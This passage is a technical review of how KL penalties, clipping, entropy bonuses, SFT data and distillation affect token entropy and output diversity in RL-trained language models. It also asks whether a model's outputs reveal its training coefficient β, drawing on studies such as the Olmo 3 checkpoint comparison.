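*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) used RL with verifiable rewards to train a Qwen model with half a billion parameters at six values of β, from 0.001 to 0.3. At 0.3, the model's diversity score on the PantryPlan task was 0.931, close to the initial policy's 0.91. On another task, MathIR, the score at the same β was only 0.099. The penalty was also strong enough to hurt accuracy badly on MathIR, where the model solved 21 percent of problems within eight attempts, compared with 82 percent for a method that rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training. Someone who saw only the MathIR outputs could easily have mistaken the strong penalty for a weak one.

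The paper's explanation is that a penalty can preserve high diversity when the reference policy is broad. A narrow reference policy on MathIR would be consistent with this. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* adds the condition that the base model be reasonably capable, since keeping a weak model near its starting point may prevent it from learning.

These few runs can't show how much more likely low diversity is under a weak KL penalty than under a strong one. Estimating this would require many runs at each β, across the range of models and training recipes that developers use.

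### From the coefficient to the distance

An observer might instead try to infer KL distance, which describes the finished model rather than a training setting. There is reasonable evidence that the distance is related to the coefficient within a single setup. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) varied β while training Pythia 1B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts, and found that larger values kept KL distance lower. It argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. This limits what KL distance can show about diversity.

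In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B models on summarization and dialogue with a range of KL coefficients, using either PPO or a new algorithm that learns the value of each token. They plotted each finished model's reward against its distance from the SFT model, much as Gao and colleagues did for the gold reward in 2022. Such curves show how much reward a policy gains as it moves away from its starting point.

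The two algorithms gave similar curves, but neither curve rose or fell smoothly. Brown and colleagues attribute the irregularity to noise in training, and they lacked the computing power to repeat the runs many times. From this study alone, an observer who knew a model's exact KL distance could estimate its reward only roughly and could not infer its diversity, which the team did not measure. GPT-4o mini, acting as a judge, preferred the new algorithm's responses to PPO's at every coefficient tested, so reward and KL distance also missed some difference between the outputs. The margins were uncertain because the comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset.

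Distance also depends on the reference policy, which developers can change during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared two ways of loosening the penalty. One keeps β fixed and resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each new round. The other keeps the original reference and lowers the coefficient to β/i in round i. If every round reaches its optimum, both give the same policy, because each reset multiplies a response's probability by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After five rounds at β = 0.1, the resets have the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.02, although the training settings still list β as 0.1.

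In practice, lowering β improved on a fixed penalty but did not match the resets. The paper suggests that each reset kept the policy near a region where the reward model was reliable, and that lowering β did not. The order of training therefore affected the outcome even though the final optimum was the same in theory. Even an observer who recovered the effective coefficient of 0.02 would not know which procedure had produced the model, or that the developer could truthfully report a β of 0.1.

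## Experiments on entropy in RL with verifiable rewards

When a program checks the answers, the model has no learned reward model to exploit, and many developers leave out the KL penalty that would guard against such exploitation. They still record token entropy during training, because a model that keeps writing the same solution stops finding better ones. Their runs show how much entropy can vary while the penalty's coefficient, β, stays fixed, often at zero.

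### Runs with no penalty

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. They used several RL algorithms, including GRPO, and set the KL coefficient to 0 by default.

Without intervention, entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and kept falling toward zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. In runs of 2,400 gradient steps, an average of 73 percent of the entropy loss and 76 percent of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 steps. By step 800, the averages were 94 and 93 percent.

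The relation between the two was regular enough to fit with a simple formula. If $R$ is accuracy on validation problems and $H$ is token entropy in nats, then

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The quantity $e^H$ is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each position, so accuracy rises in a straight line as that number shrinks toward 1. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches a ceiling of $b - a$. A model that started at 0.5 nats would have made 84 percent of its possible gain by the time its entropy reached 0.1.

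Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and predicted accuracy over the next 200. The average error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Switching between three RL algorithms didn't change the curve, but changing the model or the training data did. In these runs, a model's entropy therefore reflected how far its training had progressed along its curve. Since β was the same in every run, entropy could not reflect differences in β.

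The formula doesn't hold in every case. Cui and colleagues note that other groups saw different patterns with other starting models, or when they trained on responses from another source. When Cui and colleagues intervened to keep entropy up, they found no relationship between its level and accuracy.

### Why entropy falls

The explanation that Cui and colleagues give starts from the advantage $A$, which measures how much better than average a sampled answer scored. In an idealized model where training can adjust each probability separately, one small step of natural policy gradient changes entropy by approximately

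$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln \pi(a),\,A(a)\big),$$

where $a$ is a token or a whole response and η is the learning rate. (For the ordinary policy gradient, $\pi(a)A(a)$ replaces $A(a)$.) If the responses that score above average are mostly ones the model already considered likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If they are mostly unlikely ones, entropy rises.

In the earlier two-answer example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the covariance at the start of training is 0.198 if the common answer is right and −0.198 if the rare one is. The same algorithm with the same β can therefore lower entropy on easy problems and raise it on hard ones.

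The formula also matches the earlier one for how the optimal policy's entropy changes as the penalty weakens, because natural policy gradient with no penalty passes through the same series of policies.

Cui and colleagues tested the covariance formula by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using only samples from the current model and treating each whole response as one action. The covariance and the loss of entropy followed very similar curves, both large early in training and smaller later. The covariance stayed positive throughout, so entropy never recovered. It was also larger on problems the model usually solved than on those it usually failed, as expected if the model is reasonably calibrated, meaning that its likelier answers are more often right.

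A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. In the first training step, covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02 percent.

### Adding a KL or entropy term

Cui and colleagues then tried the two standard ways to keep entropy up. One of them, a KL penalty toward the reference model, stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. This supports the observers' inference more clearly than the mixed results from RLHF do, because the penalty had the expected effect on entropy. The lower accuracy is also a reason a developer might not use a KL penalty.

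The other remedy was an entropy bonus. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 made little difference, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 held entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the alternatives.

The team got better results by restraining only the tokens with the highest covariance. One of its methods, KL-Cov, penalizes changes in those tokens' probabilities since the model generated the current batch of responses. The penalty applied to 0.2 percent of tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 percent in the 32-billion-parameter model. When entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. KL-Cov raised average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks from GRPO's 38.6 percent to 40.6 percent for the smaller model, and from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for the larger.

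The team set KL-Cov's own KL coefficient to 1. That value is weak evidence of how close the finished model stayed to its starting point, because the penalty covers very few tokens and compares the policy with a recent version of itself. If a developer reported only "a KL coefficient of 1", a reader could easily assume the model had hardly changed.

### Clipping

PPO and GRPO often make several updates from one batch of responses. To limit the change, they compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model generated the batch. They stop pushing up the probability of a token from an above-average response once it exceeds $1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}$ times its old value, and stop pushing down the probability of a token from a below-average response once it falls below $1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}$ times its old value.

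Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that the lower and upper clipping limits have opposite effects on entropy. Suppose both thresholds are 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the upper limit stops it, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens, which lowers entropy. The lower limit stops the rare token's fall at 0.008, while the common one would have to drop to 0.72 before the limit applied, so this limit mostly protects rare tokens and raises entropy.

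Park and colleagues derived this for simplified versions of the algorithms. The direction of each effect depends on a few tokens holding most of the probability at each position, which is typical of pretrained language models.

Park and colleagues also analyze random rewards, which are equally likely to favor or penalize a response, whatever its content. To a first approximation, such rewards have no average effect on entropy without clipping, so any steady change comes from the clipping. They report that training on random rewards minimizes entropy in many model families. A model can thus lose entropy in RL without being optimized for anything useful, which weakens low entropy as evidence of hard optimization against a reward.

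The experiments in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) agree with both halves of the theory. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instruction following. Raising the upper clipping threshold to 0.4, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise further, slowed the loss of entropy and gave the best validation scores. Tightening the lower threshold from 0.2 to 0.1 also raised entropy, but the model learned less, so high entropy alone did not indicate a better run.

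### Reused samples, temperature and adaptive bonuses

Clipping matters only when the policy has changed since it generated the batch. If the model makes one update and then generates new responses, the old and current probabilities are equal and neither limit applies. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, found that this on-policy training slowed the loss of entropy considerably. Making more updates from each batch sped it up and generally lowered test accuracy. Larger batches and more responses per problem made little difference.

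The sampling temperature during training also affected entropy. He and colleagues used a temperature of 1 because at 0.6 their model entered a low-entropy state immediately on mathematics problems and soon afterward on programming problems. *Scaling Up RL* used 1.2, but found that this only raised entropy at the start and delayed its collapse.

Like Cui and colleagues, He and colleagues found that a fixed entropy bonus was very sensitive to its coefficient. They found that it was also very sensitive to the training data. They replaced it with an adaptive bonus, which the training code adjusts to keep entropy from falling below a target chosen by the developer. The final entropy depends heavily on that target. They set the KL coefficient β to zero throughout because they found that a KL penalty held back accuracy in the later stages of training. Inferring a KL penalty from the preserved entropy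 would therefore have been a mistake.

### A small penalty compared with other controls

*Scaling Up RL* compared GRPO with no KL penalty or entropy bonus to versions that added a KL penalty with β at 0.0001, a higher upper clipping threshold, or an adaptive entropy bonus. Without any of these controls, entropy dropped sharply early on and stayed low. All three controls reduced the collapse to varying degrees. The adaptive bonus was the most flexible but needed careful tuning, and the team chose to combine the KL penalty with the higher threshold.

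The visible effect of so small a β is surprising, since the optimal policy at that β would preserve almost no wrong answers. A small β may instead help by affecting how probability is divided among equally rewarded solutions, because any positive β favors keeping them in the reference policy's proportions. The experiment did not test this explanation, and GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with the numbers 1 and 2 show that training can fail to reach this optimum.

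The two teams disagree about whether a KL penalty is worthwhile. The NVIDIA team suggests that the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models, and that it still helps a model that has already learned to reason through SFT. But He and colleagues started from larger models in the same series, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, and found that the penalty hindered them. Different reference policies may partly explain the disagreement. The NVIDIA team noticed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss and shrink the updates, so it replaced its reference several times with a recent copy of the model. Its penalty, with a β of 0.0001, therefore didn't pull the model toward the original throughout training.

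### What the usual penalty fails to restrain

Even a large β may leave the policy free to drop many of the reference policy's answers. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty until its validation accuracy peaked. They then resumed training with β at 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1.0, using the peak model as both the starting point and the reference policy.

Values of β up to 0.1 only delayed the decline. At 1.0 the model was stable but stopped improving. After 100 further steps, a larger β had drastically reduced the usual divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but had reduced the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, much less.

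The two directions count different failures. The usual one is large when the policy writes things the reference policy would not. The opposite one is large when the policy no longer writes things the reference policy would. Suppose the reference gives two correct answers a probability of 0.5 each:

| Trained policy | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ (nats) | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ (nats) |
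|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.999999, 0.000001 | 0.69 | 6.21 |

Dropping the second answer adds at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL divergence in the usual direction. A policy can therefore lose half of the reference policy's answers and still be close to it by this measure, which is another reason why a small KL distance does not guarantee diversity. Huang and colleagues measured the two divergences but not entropy, so their comparison is only indirect evidence about how concentrated the outputs became.

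For each problem, their own method adds one correct response from the reference policy to the group that the model learns from, and it mixes the reference policy's probabilities into the objective. With this method, the same model continued to improve for another 200 steps, and its average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6 to 45.8 percent. Because the method has no KL penalty, a developer who used it could truthfully report a β of zero even though the reference policy had restrained training throughout.

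### The same β in different code

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two common estimators of the KL divergence in *A Comedy of Estimators*. If $\rho$ is the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the current policy's, K1 is $-\ln\rho$ and K3 is $\rho - 1 - \ln\rho$. Both give the correct divergence on average. But training uses the gradient of the KL penalty to update the model's parameters, and that gradient can be wrong even when the estimate is correct on average.

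The gradient also depends on where the code puts the estimate. Older RLHF code subtracts it from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes directly. Shah and colleagues tested all four combinations in on-policy training:

| Estimator | Where the code puts it | Average gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
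| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapse |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

When K1 is in the loss, the penalty adds noise but no pull toward the reference policy, whatever β is. The reference policy's probabilities don't depend on the parameters being trained, so they drop out of the gradient. The remaining term pushes down the probability of every sampled token, and these pushes cancel on average. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a push of size 0.1 against the common token occurs 90 percent of the time, and an opposing push of size 0.9 against the rare token occurs 10 percent of the time.

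Shah and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems at β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Qwen2.5-7B became unstable at 0.1 and 1, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became unstable at every value except 0.1. A model card for one of the unstable runs could list a β of 1, which sounds like very strong regularization.

When the K3 estimate is added to the loss, as in GRPO, it pulls the policy toward the reference, but with a different strength than the correct KL gradient. For each token, its average gradient is that of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the accidental reversal that GX-Chen and colleagues noted in GRPO. If the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the policy has reached 0.999 and 0.001, the average pull toward the reference is about 72 times as strong as the correct gradient would give at the same β.

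This complicates the result in *ARMOR*, whose main experiments put K3 in the loss. In expectation, that term penalizes the same divergence that proved hard to reduce, and sampling may explain why it was still hard. In the example, nearly all of the pull comes from the token that the policy now produces once in a thousand samples, so most batches would miss it. Huang and colleagues found similar validation results with an estimator whose gradient is correct, which suggests that the decline in accuracy, at least, did not come from the choice of K3.

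### Collapse as failed training

The word "collapse" in this literature doesn't always refer to diversity. *TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a recipe for terminal agents, uses it to mean that training failed. Runs often broke down after about 300 steps, and the paper's chart of the problem plots training reward. Lambert's remark that a small KL penalty made collapse less severe in TMax is therefore not evidence that a penalty preserves varied output. The paper itself lists the KL coefficient β as 0 and doesn't compare it with other values.

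Ivison and colleagues made their runs more stable with three changes, none of which was a KL penalty. They stored the model's output layer at higher numerical precision, which brought the probabilities calculated during training closer to those calculated during generation. They raised the number of attempts at each task from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch size the same. They also made the system that runs the agents' commands more reliable, which sometimes let training run smoothly to 1,000 steps instead of breaking down at 300. The paper gives no figures for token entropy or output diversity, so it doesn't show how a KL penalty affects either. The instability and collapse that Shah and colleagues describe are also failures of training.

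### What low entropy indicates about β

If an observer knew that a model came from one of the four runs in *Scaling Up RL*, its entropy would help somewhat to identify which one. Very low entropy would point to the run with no controls, where β was zero. High entropy would leave three candidates, only one of which had high entropy because of a KL penalty. In the RLVR experiments that compared entropy with and without a KL penalty, the penalty kept entropy higher, so low entropy is modest evidence that training had no effective KL penalty. It is equally evidence against a raised clipping threshold or a well-tuned entropy bonus.

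Many recipes, including those for the Olmo 3 models, set β to zero, but clipping thresholds and the number of updates per batch can still change entropy substantially in these recipes. Problem difficulty also matters, because training on problems that a model already tends to solve makes its outputs less diverse faster. Several of the teams behind these recipes discarded problems that the model always solved or always failed, and this filtering also changes which problems drive the loss of entropy.

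Entropy is weak evidence even of how long a model trained. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the first 800 of 2,400 steps accounted for 94 percent of the entropy loss. Someone measuring entropy could therefore tell a model trained for 800 steps from one stopped in the first few dozen, but could hardly tell it from one trained for all 2,400. Cui and colleagues also measured entropy on the mathematics and programming problems used in training. An outsider who asks a finished assistant for jokes or stories is measuring something else, and may be seeing the effects of a different stage of its training.

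## Comparing checkpoints along open training pipelines

An assistant may already repeat itself before RL begins, because SFT teaches it to imitate a limited set of examples, which often come from other models that have gone through RL. A few developers publish a checkpoint from the end of each training stage, so researchers can measure how much variety each stage removes.

### Three routes from one base model

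Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, are the base model and 12 models from three lineages that start from it.

- Think reasons at length before it answers. Its SFT used about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and RLVR followed.
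- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint and used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. It then went through DPO and the same kind of RLVR.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. Its six models went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

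None of the RL stages used a KL penalty.

The team tested every model on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. For each prompt they sampled 16 responses at a temperature of 0.6, removed any reasoning and compared the final answers. The table shows the change in average SBERT diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

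| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Base diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The average SBERT score was 0.32 for the base model, 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 responses from a finished assistant were about as varied as two unrelated ones.

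These results are evidence against the observers' inference. The RL coefficient β was zero in all three lineages, so it can't explain why one kept 93 percent of its diversity and the others little more than a third. Inferring the penalty from the outputs would have wrongly suggested that RL-Zero had a strong one.

The same penalty-free RL stage also had opposite effects on Think and Instruct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced Instruct's diversity by 37 percent of the base model's level and left Think's unchanged. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think had so little diversity left that RL could only increase it, while Instruct's could still fall.

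They also recommend RL without a KL penalty to undo some of the narrowing. Their comparison can't support that advice, because it includes no run with a penalty.

### The two-teacher explanation

Think and Instruct went through the same stages in the same order, so Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference at SFT to the data. Two related models wrote all of Think's examples, which probably covered only a small part of the range of possible responses.

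A second teacher can add only limited variety. The entropy of an even mixture of two distributions is at most their average entropy plus ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. If each teacher always gave one fixed answer to a question, a student that imitated both perfectly would give at most two different answers.

Instruct's examples came from more sources, and SFT on them raised its diversity from Think's level, 38 percent of the base model's, to 62 percent. (The 38 percent loss in the table compares Instruct with the base model.) A penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint would have worked against this recovery.

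Other work supports the idea that SFT moves the variety of a model's output toward that of its training data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can reduce diversity collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that SFT has no inherent tendency to reduce variety. Some of the models it tested were less varied than their target data and others were more varied, and fine-tuning could bring both groups closer to the data.

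In practice, supervised fine-tuning still usually reduces diversity. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models from several families and found that their outputs became less varied. They attribute this to the models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting some of what they learned in pretraining.

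### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Some of the lost diversity didn't matter to users, because it came from the base model giving different wrong answers. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among the correct responses alone. On GSM8K, the SBERT score across all responses fell from 0.172 for the base model to 0.051 for Think. Among correct responses it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop about 70 percent as large.

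The estimated share that remains is 83 percent for instruction following, 57 to 64 percent for mathematics, 38 percent for MBPP (a set of short Python problems) and under 10 percent for HumanEval, another programming test. These shares are rough. For example, the MBPP share is 65 percent rather than 38 when calculated from the finished Think model's own scores. The comparison also covers different problems for different models, because it includes only problems with at least two correct responses, and the base model reaches two mostly on easier problems.

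Repeated sampling helps less when a model's correct answers are less varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points. Think was already right 93 percent of the time, and its 16 answers were nearly identical.

### Suppressing the reasoning

Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might itself have made the answers less diverse. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning block, which made the Think checkpoints skip the reasoning. They conclude that diversity did not recover, and that its loss came from the training data and was encoded in the model's weights.

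Their scores for the finished Think model support this on 12 of the 15 tasks, where the average SBERT score was 0.118 both with and without reasoning. On the other three tasks, all summarization, the average doubled without reasoning, from 0.115 to 0.237, about halfway back to the base model's 0.361. But the summaries got much worse. On news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the share that a judge model preferred to the reference summaries fell from 98 to 50 percent. Much of the regained variety may therefore have come from bad summaries.

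In this test, Think without its reasoning solved about 49 percent of a set of algebra problems, as did the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. RL-Zero's correct answers were about twice as varied, with an SBERT score of 0.119 against 0.055. Higher accuracy therefore does not fully explain why Think's answers are less varied.

### Varied wording, similar meaning

EAD, which measures variety of wording, often moved in the opposite direction from SBERT. On the story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while SBERT fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues take this to mean that the trained models express the same content in varied words.

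Part of the rise in EAD may come from less repetition within each response. EAD counts this as well as repetition between responses, and base models often get stuck in loops when they write stories. If a model went from writing 16 looping responses on different subjects to writing 16 fluent versions of one story, its EAD would rise and its SBERT score would fall. On GSM8K, however, EAD fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

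A third measure is whether responses contradict one another. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think's responses had 78 percent less SBERT diversity than the base model's, but they still contradicted each other slightly more than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected a real range of views or inconsistency.

### How much RL-Zero can show

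RL-Zero's 93 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these models improved very little, and a policy that barely changes keeps its diversity with or without a penalty. They solved between 50 and 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model.

A later version of the RL-Zero code model, trained for more steps, did improve greatly, from 1.6 to 66.5 percent first-attempt accuracy on HumanEval. Its responses overall were as varied as the base model's, but its correct solutions were less varied, with an SBERT score of 0.071 compared with 0.123. The base model's score is uncertain because it solved so few of these problems.

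The average also hides large losses on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. Three of the six RL-Zero models lost between 44 and 51 percent of the base model's diversity on it, while the two versions with longer training lost almost none.

The RL-Zero result need not conflict with the RLVR experiments in which token entropy fell steeply when β was zero. Those experiments measured uncertainty about the next token on the kinds of problems used in training, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compared the meaning of final answers, mostly on other tasks, and did not report token entropy. A model can become much more certain of its wording and notation without its answers becoming more alike in meaning. The lower temperature would also have reduced the base model's token-level uncertainty before the comparison.

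Results were mixed on tasks close to the training rewards. The original RL-Zero code model lost 18 percent of the base model's diversity on MBPP and 38 percent on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can predict a program's output, but gained 13 percent on HumanEval. So RL without a penalty narrowed some of the outputs it was optimizing, though far less than SFT narrowed Think's outputs.

The comparison has other limits. It covers only one model family at one size, and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* reports that SFT reduces diversity more in larger models. The training data was not randomly assigned. Besides differing from Think's in the number of teachers, Instruct's data left out reasoning and added examples of calling software functions. Instruct also had two rounds of SFT where Think had one.

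Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 may have exaggerated the losses. It leaves two answers with probabilities of 0.5 each unchanged but turns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 into 0.86 and 0.14, so an already somewhat narrow model looks narrower. The base model was the only one Karouzos and colleagues also tested at a temperature of 1. Its SBERT diversity was 11 percent lower at the study's settings than at that temperature, a small change compared with Think's 62 percent loss.

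### Entropy and the length of SFT

SFT can push token entropy close to zero before any RL. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a small open model, on mathematics solutions and saved checkpoints during training. The second and third rows show the model after 2 and 32 passes through the data.

| SFT checkpoint | Training loss | Token entropy | Solved on one attempt | Added by further attempts |
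|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undertrained | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| 2 passes | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| 32 passes | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

A training loss of 0.002 means the model gave each token of the recorded solutions a probability of about 0.998, so it had practically memorized them. When a prompt has only one example response, the standard SFT loss is lowest if the model gives that response a probability of 1, even if other responses are just as good.

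The extra 30 passes cut token entropy by 87 percent and barely raised single-attempt accuracy. With several attempts, the share of problems the model solved fell from 30.5 to 27.0 percent. Earlier in training, entropy had fallen while the benefit of further attempts grew, so a modest fall in entropy did not by itself mean the model had lost useful variety.

Liu and colleagues then trained the checkpoints with RL. The one with the lowest entropy gained less reward than the 2-pass checkpoint, and its weights changed less. An observer who took its low entropy as a sign of heavy RL would have concluded the opposite of what happened. Averaging that checkpoint's weights equally with the base model's before RL restored much of the token entropy, so developers can also change entropy this way, without a KL penalty.

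The SFT loss function also affects how much entropy a model has when RL begins. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes an alternative to the standard loss, called GEM. Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that training with GEM is equivalent to fitting a sharpened copy of the model's distribution to the data, which lets the model stay flatter. Suppose one answer is nine times as common as another in the examples and the sharpening uses a temperature of 0.5. A model that fits the data perfectly under GEM then has odds of only 3 to 1 and an entropy of 0.56 nats, compared with 0.33 under the standard loss. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but two developers who fine-tune on the same examples with different losses could still begin RL with quite different reference policies.

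### Which stage is to blame

Earlier studies disagree about when in training models lose diversity. In *Mind the Gap*, Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) found the steepest loss at DPO. They tested the checkpoints of two older models, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B, on 53 story prompts. For each prompt they generated 50 stories at a temperature of 1, each starting from the opening words of a different human story. After DPO, the models' stories covered a much smaller part of the range of the human stories. SFT also reduced diversity, while RLVR had little effect.

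In reasoning tasks, the evidence suggests that SFT causes diversity collapse. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* finds that as SFT improves accuracy on a single attempt, the chance of solving a problem in several attempts falls quickly, and that RL doesn't restore it. Dang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models overfit during SFT because the examples cover only a few of the possible solutions. Karouzos and colleagues cite *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* as attributing collapse in creative tasks to the reward-based step, but its abstract doesn't single out either stage.

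The choice of task can't fully explain the disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues also tested story writing, where SFT removed 56 percent of base diversity in Think and 49 percent in Instruct, while DPO removed 6 and 9 percent. The studies also used different models, training data and measures, and any of these could account for the difference from Peeperkorn and colleagues' result.

Measuring losses as percentages of the base model's diversity also makes early stages look worse, because a later stage can remove only what is left. In Instruct, DPO removed 23 of the 62 points left after SFT, or 37 percent, almost the same proportion that Instruct had lost by the end of SFT. In Think, DPO removed only about a tenth of what remained. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the response pairs that DPO trains on. In their explanation, a model that has already collapsed produces better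 and worse responses that are nearly alike, so DPO has little difference to amplify. In a more varied model, DPO makes the less typical responses less likely.

So how much diversity a model loses at one stage depends heavily on the stages before it, and an outsider who sees only the finished assistant cannot tell how much of the total loss each stage caused.

### Self-distillation

Distillation can reduce the diversity of a model's outputs even when the teacher is the model itself. In on-policy self-distillation, the model answers a question several times and a program identifies a correct response. A copy of the model with both the question and that response in its context serves as the teacher. Training then moves the model's token probabilities toward the copy's.

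*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* derives the best policy under a simplified version of this method that includes a KL penalty. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $d$ is the correct response shown to the teacher, then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_d\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]\right).$$

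The term in brackets replaces the reward. It is large for responses that resemble the ones given to the teacher, and these are usually responses the model was already likely to produce.

Suppose two correct answers, A and B, have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, and the teacher is shown each answer with that probability. When shown A, the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9, and when shown B, it gives each answer 0.5. The best policy then gives A a probability of 0.84 at β = 0 and 0.80 at β = 1. Ordinary penalized RL would leave A at 0.75 for any positive β, because both answers receive the same reward.

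The paper also tested self-distillation on science questions, starting from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. With a single attempt, self-distillation scored 69.1 percent and GRPO scored 62.0 percent. But with 16 attempts, self-distillation scored 75.5 percent and GRPO scored 84.0 percent. In a separate path-finding task, giving the teacher more varied demonstrations from another model did not prevent the loss of diversity.

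Token entropy ranked the models incorrectly for diversity collapse on the science questions. The GRPO models had the lowest entropy, which would suggest they had collapsed, yet they gained the most from repeated attempts.

### Narrowness inherited from a teacher

Ordinary distillation can pass on the effects of RL to a model that never went through it. Suppose one developer's RL run moves a teacher's probabilities for two answers from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1). A second developer samples many of the teacher's answers and uses them for SFT on a base model that also starts at (0.5, 0.5). The SFT loss is lowest when the student matches the proportions in its data, so the student also ends up at (0.9, 0.1), even though its developer used no reward and no β. If the data contained only one teacher answer per question, the student could become even narrower than the teacher.

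Some of the diversity that Think lost at SFT may trace back to RL at DeepSeek, which used it to train R1, one of Think's two teachers. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the teachers' own diversity, so their figures don't show how much of the loss Think inherited and how much SFT added. The same uncertainty applies to text-davinci-002, which OpenAI fine-tuned on the outputs of earlier models.

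Later training may not restore diversity that a model lost at an earlier stage. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* cites evidence that when SFT leaves a model nearly certain of particular outputs, preference training can collapse as well. It also notes that linguistic diversity gradually declines when developers repeatedly fine-tune models on text generated by earlier models.

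A strong KL penalty in later RL would help to preserve inherited narrowness, because the reference policy would be the narrow student itself.

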